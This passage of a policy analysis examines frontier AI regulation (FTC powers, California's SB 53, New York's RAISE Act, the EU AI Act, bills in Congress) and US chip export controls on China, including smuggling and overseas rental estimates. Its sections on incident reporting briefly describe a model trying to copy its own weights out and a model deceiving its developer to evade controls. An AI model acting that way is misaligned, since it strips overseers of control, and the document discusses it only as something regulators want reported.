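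This argument is right, but it works best for plain factual claims. If a company announces that an independent board committee oversees its safety audits and no such committee exists, the FTC has a straightforward case. The FTC would find it much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust". The accord also sets no deadline, so a company without an auditor can say it is still looking for one.

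The August framework is even harder to enforce this way, because a deception case requires a statement that could mislead consumers, and consumers haven't seen the framework. The statement must also matter to their decisions. Someone who pays for a chatbot for homework help may not care how the developer guards its model weights, even though a theft could hurt millions of other people. A company can also withdraw a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its implied promise to pause.

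Another weakness is that the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Under the FTC Act, the commission can sue for relief when someone breaks one of its specific rules or commits a deceptive act that a final order already covers. It therefore has to get an order before it can sue for relief over an ordinary broken promise.

A second offence can be very expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 FTC order on privacy. Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does* adds that some cases have cost digital businesses $100 million or more in refunds or penalties. But those cases mostly involve customers who lost money, such as subscribers charged without permission. It's hard to calculate a refund for a safety test that a developer skipped. In August the FTC (2026) finalised settlements with Cox Media Group and two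 other firms over false claims about an AI marketing service. The three firms paid $930,000 in total. A penalty of that size would hardly deter a developer that stands to gain $400 million by skipping a month of tests, as in the earlier example.

The FTC's willingness to act has varied. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake reviews, citing the White House's AI policy among its reasons. But the law firm Mintz (2026) notes that the complaint never alleged that anyone had posted a fake review. The case concerned what customers might do with a tool, so cancelling the order is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a company that lied about its own safety work.

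The commission has since become more aggressive. In October 2026 it confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the commission wants marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, which an agency would need to compare the companies' promises with their conduct. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of a federal task force on whether existing liability law can be applied to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

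The FTC is a real threat to a company that lies about something specific, but it can't make a company promise more, and it usually acts after the harm is done.

### What the binding laws require

California, New York and the European Union have each written duties for frontier developers into law. None of them requires a licence before release.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
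|---|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^25 training operations |
| Company size | Most duties start above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million in annual revenue | Any |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who checks | Attorney general and the state emergency office | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
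| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

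That ban lets California's attorney general seek a fine for a first offence without having to show that a false statement influenced customers, which the FTC can't easily do. However, the fine is only $1 million, one four-hundredth of what the developer in the example would gain by releasing early.

The EU's fines are much larger. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, 3% is $1.5 billion. The same developer would find it cheaper to wait if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was above 27%. European law also requires more of developers. They must assess and reduce the serious risks of their models, while SB 53 mostly requires them to describe how they do so and follow that description. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

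Developers can show they comply with the EU law by following its code of practice. Those who sign the safety chapter commit to writing a framework, reporting on each model before release and, in most cases, bringing in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but the law's underlying duties apply whether or not a developer signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The full reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most.

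California also keeps a lot from the public. Incident reports are exempt from its public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. When Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, readers had only the company's general explanation. A rule like California's would at least preserve the original for an investigator.

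Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only four months ago. In California, the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating. Whichever side was right, the law has a weakness, because companies write the rules they are held to and can benefit from wording them unclearly.

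Lawyers have also sued under older laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law, as Engadget reports. A class action over the Hugging Face breach relies on California's law against computer fraud, according to Duball.

### One policy for the law and another for everything else

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk that a model sabotages its developer or escapes control. The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it thinks good practice should be, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

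Having two documents is convenient for a company. It must keep the promises in the legal one and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can put more ambitious goals in the voluntary one without risking a fine for missing them. This may encourage companies to write down goals they would otherwise keep to themselves, but it also gives them a reason to move burdensome promises out of the binding document.

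SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. The law requires a company to have a framework but doesn't set a maximum level of risk or specify when development must stop, so it gave Anthropic no reason to keep that promise.

California's law has improved on the voluntary arrangements. A large developer there now risks a fine if it publishes no framework or ignores the one it has, while companies that did the same after the Seoul summit faced none. The law's ban on false statements also covers more than the required framework, so a company can break the law by lying about catastrophic risk in a blog post or a voluntary policy.

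### Which incidents count

A deadline for reporting incidents helps only if the law counts the right events. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
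- serious harm to property or the environment

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a software company and copies its source code. Nobody is hurt and no power station shuts down. One lawyer could argue that the copying seriously harmed the company's property, but another could reply that the company still has its code. If the agent also took Europeans' personal data, the clause on fundamental rights might apply. Whether the developer has to report the incident would then depend on which files were on the server, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

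The definition also misses failures that cause no damage. If a model tries to copy its own weights to an outside server and a firewall stops it, the attempt leads to none of the four results. Regulators would still want to hear about it, since a similar attempt might succeed next time. The Act also may not fully cover unreleased models, such as an OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face breach. Its duties apply to companies that put models on the European market, and lawyers can dispute how far those duties cover a model that a company has used only for its own tests.

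The code of practice partly fills these gaps. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights, compared with two days for disrupted infrastructure and ten for a death. But the code is only a way of meeting the Act's duties, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to report a breach that falls outside the Act's definition. That definition is so loose that it's hard to say whether OpenAI broke the law by not telling the AI Office about the RubyGems incident.

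California's definition is also narrow. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. The definition does include one important warning sign that requires no injury: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

### What the bills in Congress would add

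Three proposals in Congress would go much further than the accord. None had become law by 4 December 2026, when Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers could release most models without anyone's permission. Trahan told Nolan that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her bill would therefore address one of the main objections to the August framework.

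Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This licensing requirement would end light-touch regulation for those models.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could give officials the kind of access that METR got only by invitation. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months, a long time in this industry.

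An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run compulsory reviews. Hawley supported Trump's June order but told Roll Call he would go further.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Schiff's bill would make developers wait for approval, while Anthropic's would let them release a model unless officials could stop it in time. It may be impossible to prove that a rare, unprecedented disaster is imminent. The draft also provides for weaker oversight than the federal agency Amodei has publicly called for.

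### The dispute over state laws

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, the company said it would rewrite the wording, which it called "not precise enough". All three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

The White House has tried to override state AI rules for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure the White House had backed (Tech Policy Press, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). That December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state rules, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard.

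Supporters of a single standard argue that 50 different laws would be expensive to follow and that California shouldn't set policy for the whole country. The cost argument is reasonable for AI laws in general, which cover everything from chatbots to hiring software. It is much weaker for frontier models, because few companies have to comply and New York deliberately brought its law close to California's. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger, would usually meet both states' deadlines.

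If Congress overrode the state laws and passed nothing else, the main American rules written specifically for frontier safety would be an accord without penalties and a framework that the public can't read. Illinois would lose the most, because its law requires an outside audit, which goes further than anything in California's or New York's law.

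## How chip controls are meant to slow a rival

None of these rules applies to a developer in Hangzhou. Chip controls are meant to slow a rival without needing its consent, by leaving it with less compute than it would otherwise have.

A developer uses compute to train models, to run experiments that lead to better ones, and to serve finished models to users. Suppose the leading developer has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 for its biggest training run, 30,000 for experiments and 60,000 for customers. A rival with 10,000 equally good chips could match the training run only by using every chip it has, leaving none for experiments or customers. So one impressive model from a lab that is short of chips doesn't show that the controls have failed.

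The chips used to run models for users matter more as models do more work on their own. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country's power will depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times the chips, it can run about ten times as many AI agents to write software or look for security flaws.

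A rival can link many weaker chips together, but this is expensive. Matching the arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s takes about 6,700 H20s, which need more electricity and space and lose some efficiency because they exchange more results with each other. The H20's fast memory makes this less of a handicap for generating answers with a trained model than for training one.

A fixed limit also gets tighter over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chip sold elsewhere would get about seven times faster in four years, while the best chip the rival can legally buy would stay the same. The effect disappears if the government raises the limit, as it did for the H200, or if the rival's own chips improve as quickly.

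*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it has already trained. People elsewhere can then run the published model on American chips.

### A simple estimate of the delay

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Suppose the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, and a rival has k times less compute than the leader used for its newest model. After t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of g^t, so the rival can match that model when g^t = k. The delay in years is

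$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that g is about 6. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, measured how much capability rose with compute among models built in the same way, and attributed the rest of the progress to better algorithms. With g = 6, a tenfold shortage of compute causes a delay of about 15 months.

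If the rival's compute also grows by a factor of h each year, the denominator becomes ln g + ln h. With h at 2.5, the delay falls to about 10 months. The shortages and the growth rate are illustrative, not measurements of China's position.

| Rival's shortage of compute | Delay if its compute stays fixed | Delay if its compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 months | 5 months |
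| 10-fold | 15 months | 10 months |
| 30-fold | 23 months | 15 months |
| 100-fold | 31 months | 20 months |

The delay grows slowly with the shortage. If smuggling doubles the rival's compute, the delay falls by less than five months, so controls can still work despite a lot of smuggling. But this also limits how much delay controls can add. If the rival would have had a fifth of the leader's compute without controls and has a tenth with them, the controls add less than five months.

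The January 2026 decision to allow H200 sales looks more important on this measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that it would narrow the gap per chip from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. If both sides had the same number of chips, that would cut the delay from 21 months to between eight and nine.

The value of g is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models. Their central estimates were 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. If g is 50, a tenfold shortage of compute delays the rival by only seven months. If g is 1, algorithms don't improve, and the rival never catches up unless it gets more compute.

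The most important assumption is that new methods reach the rival at once. If they take six months to arrive and the rival's compute is fixed, the delay rises from 15 months to 21. Keeping algorithms secret for six months would then add as much delay as cutting the rival's compute by about 60%. A rival would catch up sooner if it invented better methods and kept them to itself, or if it trained its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is known as distillation.

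The formula also assumes that both sides devote the same share of their compute to training, and that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. Ho and colleagues made the second assumption because they had too little data to test it.

### Can better algorithms replace chips?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls rest on an outdated view of hardware. Developers increasingly improve models by making algorithms more efficient, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model despite limited access to chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares today's controls with those of the Cold War, suggests that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation by forcing engineers to write more efficient code.

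A chip shortage probably does encourage efficiency, but to cancel out a tenfold shortage, the rival's methods would have to be ten times as efficient as the leader's, and stay that way. Hendrycks and colleagues note that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data, so these companies have a strong incentive to copy any method that halves their compute costs. Once a method is public, the developer with more chips can do more with it.

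Chatham House is right that better algorithms limit how long controls can keep a rival from gaining any particular ability. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years. But the leader benefits from the same improvement and can use its extra compute to train a better model.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hardware is important because the compute used to train a model has a correlation of over 95% with its benchmark performance. This figure probably exaggerates the role of compute, because newer models have usually had both more compute and better algorithms, and a simple correlation can't separate their effects.

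Their paper also supports controls on China less strongly than it first appears to. Its export control proposals mainly concern terrorists and small hostile states. It predicts that a superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than accept a large disadvantage, which suggests that controls on China could become dangerous if they worked too well.

Chatham House adds that the race depends partly on who gets AI into wide use first. This is an odd argument against chip controls, because serving millions of people takes a lot of chips. The argument is stronger for small models that can run on a phone.

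Its other complaint is that smugglers get chips past the controls. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, replies that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, at high prices and without warranties. It argues that this makes it hard to build and maintain the large, uniform clusters that training requires. The argument is plausible while smuggling stays small, but less so if smugglers can deliver whole shipments of servers.

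Chatham House would keep the chip controls and add limits on large training runs, restrictions on how people query powerful models, and identity checks on cloud customers. A rival would find it harder to get around all of these than just one. The November 2026 rule on remote access is a step towards the checks on cloud customers.

### Huawei's gains and Nvidia's losses

Controls could also give China a stronger chip industry. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) describes how Chinese AI companies five years earlier relied overwhelmingly on American technology and wrote their software for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. When they could no longer count on getting Nvidia's chips, they turned to domestic suppliers, above all Huawei, which used the demand to expand its research and production. Castro heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation,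 a think tank whose supporters include corporations.

FDD replies that China wanted its own chips long before the controls. A state fund began investing billions in the industry in 2014, and the "Made in China 2025" plan followed a year later. Both accounts can be true, since the government already wanted domestic chips but many Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's until the supply became unreliable. The controls probably led more of those companies to buy the domestic chips that the government was already supporting.

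Lifting the controls might not win Chinese customers back. Castro reports that Chinese agencies and industry associations have often opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased the rules. FDD expects that China would stockpile the American chips, learn what it could from them and keep replacing them.

The controls also cover the machines and memory needed to make chips, so more demand for Huawei's chips doesn't automatically lead to more supply. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has made fairly advanced chips with older machines, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that a far smaller share of them are usable than at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry. Castro accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse technology. The disagreement is largely about whether a few years of delay are worth facing a stronger competitor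 afterwards.

Castro also argues that American firms are losing revenue and influence while their former customers help fund their competitors. FDD points to Nvidia's market value of about $4 trillion in 2025. That figure shows the controls haven't crippled Nvidia, but it doesn't show how much more Nvidia would have sold without them.

Satellite export controls are a discouraging precedent for chip controls. Merton writes in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that a 1999 law restricted exports of American satellite technology to keep it from China, and unintentionally helped European manufacturers. The American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, though the controls may not explain the whole fall because the first figure predates the law by four years. Nvidia loses little today if it can sell all its chips outside China.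 The more serious danger is that Huawei could use its protected home market to become a competitor in other countries.

### Does the case depend on a breakthrough?

How much a delay is worth depends on what happens during it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) discusses an argument by Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman. They argue that the right chip policy depends largely on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, or heading for a long plateau.

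If superintelligence is close and requires the best chips, holding China back for a few years could let American companies build it first and give the United States a lasting economic and military advantage. But if progress has stalled, the controls mostly give Huawei the Chinese market. In February 2026, Brookings judged that scaling up models seemed to have "hit a wall" and concluded that looser controls were probably right.

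The premise of a plateau was already doubtful at the time, because Ho and colleagues had reported two months earlier that the leading models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Their method often raises false alarms, so this alone wasn't conclusive. The evidence against a plateau grew later in 2026, when Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos Preview and METR found that the company's progress had sped up.

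Brookings argued for looser controls on the grounds that progress had stalled. Progress is now rapid, so the same reasoning supports stricter controls, although rapid progress doesn't prove that a decisive breakthrough is near.

A delay can also be useful without any breakthrough. If American models can find security flaws ten months before Chinese models can, software companies have ten months to fix them. But faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay. If its pace doubles, so that g rises from 6 to 36, a tenfold shortage delays the rival by less than eight months instead of 15, even though the rival is just as far behind in capability.

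### What Cold War controls achieved

The United States has tried this before. From 1949 to 1994, it coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc with Japan and most of its NATO allies through an informal committee called CoCom. Like the chip controls, these rules treated fast and slow computers differently. According to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, Washington strictly controlled faster computers but let Britain sell its slower ones to the East, partly to keep Britain committed to CoCom.

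The Soviet Union fell far behind the United States in computing. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that the Soviets made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with 16,000 in the United States. The agency thought export controls had so far kept the Soviets from getting the equipment and know-how to mass-produce integrated circuits. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at between three years and more than ten, depending on the component.

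But most of the causes the CIA listed in 1985 were internal. Central planning made it hard to change a design, secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and managers had little reason to risk missing their production quotas by trying something new.

Even legal access to Western technology often helped little. A Japanese firm sold the Soviets an entire factory for a type of computer memory and handed it over in December 1976, the same year the firm itself stopped making that type. The factory was supposed to produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months because Soviet metals were not good enough.

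Estimates of what the controls achieved vary widely. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control effort, that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade. But the department had an interest in showing that controls mattered. In a 1986 report cited by Merton, the CIA put the semiconductor gap at eight to nine years and said that controls were only "possibly" a factor.

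*U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) adds that the gap did not close when Washington relaxed its controls in 1969. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) traces much of the gap to the Soviets' own decision to keep their distance from Western computing. *The Cold War History of Export Controls* (Galeev and Sastry) says instead that CoCom worked, although much of its evidence concerns smuggling and weak enforcement. The controls plausibly slowed the Soviets in particular technologies, but nobody has convincingly separated their effect from that of central planning.

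China is much better than the Soviet Union was at using foreign technology, as its solar and battery industries show. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats this as a reason to expect the controls to fail. But this skill also means that China loses more when it is denied chips, because a Chinese AI lab could put extra chips to work immediately, whereas extra computers would often have sat idle in Soviet offices.

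Small leaks in export controls probably matter less now than they did during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, Japanese and Norwegian companies sold the Soviets machine tools that helped make their submarines quieter, a sale that Merton values at only $17 million. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, needs thousands of chips and has to keep replacing them as better ones appear.

Keeping allies committed to export controls is harder than it was during the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals, and its companies can get around the controls by renting chips abroad.

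CoCom also weakened its own controls, granting thousands of exceptions a year when relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s. Something similar happened in 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again by August, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. If Chinese companies expect more deals like this, they can stockpile chips whenever sales reopen, which makes the next round of controls less effective.

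## How many advanced chips Chinese developers can use

The delay that chip controls cause depends on how much compute Chinese developers can still get. They can use chips bought before the controls, chips bought legally since, smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries and Chinese-made chips.

The fullest public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk. It converts every chip into H100 equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Its figures run roughly to the end of 2025.

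| Route | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before October 2022 | 63,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 for both legal routes together | 2% |
| Bought legally since then | 400,000 | (see above) | 14% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
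| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

A colleague working separately estimated how many chips China would need to train and serve its models. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts the two results at roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million. The ranges are wide, so the match could partly be luck. A reader who replied to the first article supplied another rough check, an official Chinese figure of 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If officials were counting 16-bit operations, that equals 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million ChinaTalk found inside China.

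The total covers the whole country, including chips that leading AI developers can't use. Press reports in 2025 suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, many of them in badly run data centres that state-owned companies had built. ChinaTalk also didn't subtract chips that have burned out.

### Legal purchases

Chinese companies bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the October 2022 rule. These are now a small part of the supply, because an A100 has less than a third of the computing power of an H100. The flaw in that rule let China buy more computing power than this. In the year before the government fixed it, Nvidia sold China about 237,000 A800s and H800s, equivalent to 155,000 H100s. That was two and a half times as much computing power as China had bought in the two years before the controls.

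China then bought about 1.5 million H20s, worth 224,000 H100s on this measure, though more than that for running finished models.

Since December 2025 the Trump administration has also approved sales of much better chips. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to ship by the end of May, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed on 19 November 2026. The approved chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Tencent got approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

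If all of these had been H200s and had arrived, they would have added 879,000 H100 equivalents, almost twice the total China had legally bought before. But very few seem to have arrived. Brookings found that Chinese companies had bought no H200s by mid-May because Beijing objected. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that a Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

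So we can learn a lot about American policy from the approvals, but almost nothing about China's current supply. The approvals could still add to that supply later, because Beijing can drop its objections whenever its companies need the chips badly enough.

### Smuggled chips

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though it thought the number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers 2024 and 2025 together. Its central estimate is 466,000 chips, with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, and its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. This is higher than ChinaTalk's figure mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after the H100. A Blackwell B200 has about two and a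 half times the computing power of an H100.

Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It first took the almost 300,000 H100 equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing. It reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China, where the trade is legal, by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000.

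The detection rate is the weakest part. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders have noticed about a quarter of the smuggling, partly because that is roughly the rate for tax evasion, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The second method avoids this problem, though some of the same cases feed into both. (Barik, in The Indian Express, credits Epoch AI with an estimate of two million chips, but even the top of the range in its April report is only 1.1 million.)

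Customs records provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on smugglers being caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of the servers may not have contained AI chips.

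Super Micro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with it, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. According to the indictment, an intermediary company ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and brokers sent most of them on to China. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. Asia Society, in a commentary that favours tighter controls, says the scheme got past the American compliance system with a method as simple as relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse.

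The other big case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors may not all have gone to China, and Megaspeed says it complies with the law. American investigators began looking at the company in 2024, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Reuters reports that the American government did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 2026.

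Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases. This weakens FDD's argument that smuggled chips arrive in batches too small and irregular for large clusters. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that China has built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, including Blackwells, though industry insiders say the clusters fall far short of what training requires. By contrast, C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million in total. Stopping one operation on Super Micro's scale would reduce smuggling far more than catching dozens of small dealers.

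### Did Chinese developers train on Blackwells?

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China. Barik describes the evidence, published by a group called Unemployment Labs, as numerical fingerprints in the models that are consistent with Blackwell hardware.

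The finding makes it more likely that these companies had access to Blackwells, but it can't show how many they had, where the chips were, or whether the companies broke the law. A fingerprint would look the same whether a developer trained on smuggled Blackwells in China or on rented ones in Malaysia, and officials hadn't been treating rentals as illegal.

### Renting chips abroad

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Lawyers generally understood this to mean that a Chinese company couldn't buy the chips abroad but could pay somebody else to run them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's top importers of AI chips.

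In March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. According to OODA Loop, the drives held 80 terabytes of training data, and their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. The engineers planned to train a model there and take it home.

Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips abroad for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. The customer only has to send in the training data and retrieve the finished model. The Wall Street Journal reports that many Chinese labs trained their models in places like Malaysia and Indonesia.

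The amount of computing power Chinese developers rent is the least certain number in this count. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an Institute for Progress projection that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's central estimate was already above a third in spring 2026. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's compute. That would make rentals about 38% of the total, but the figure depends on the share of cloud capacity assumed.

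### The November 2026 rule

The government restricted large rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It has two main parts:

- Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the bureau considers the risk of diversion from these countries unacceptable. Some shipments to American-owned companies are exempt, but those companies have to report them.
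- Sellers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres that share work count as one.

The second part also covers chips that are already installed. A data centre that starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence, even if the original sale was legal. Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

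The new threshold is low enough to rule out frontier training. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the point at which California's law starts to apply. If the servers rented in Malaysia each held eight H100s, as is common, the rental was about three times the new threshold.

A company could apparently rent 7,000 H100s and still stay below the threshold by using 700 in each of ten unconnected data centres. That arrangement would be nearly useless for one big training run, but it would work well for answering users' questions. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products, are also exempt. The same chips can often train a language model, so officials would need to know what the customer is running.

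The rule relies heavily on what sellers know. According to National Law Review, sellers must keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who ultimately owns them, and treat missing information as a warning sign. A Chinese company with a convincing local front could still pass these checks. The Wall Street Journal reports that Chinese companies are exploring ways to rent chips in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious ties to China. Insiders think this would be risky and that clusters big enough for training would be hard to find.

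It's unclear whether the rule would survive a legal challenge. The bureau claims that its 2023 rule already banned these rentals, despite its earlier advice. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

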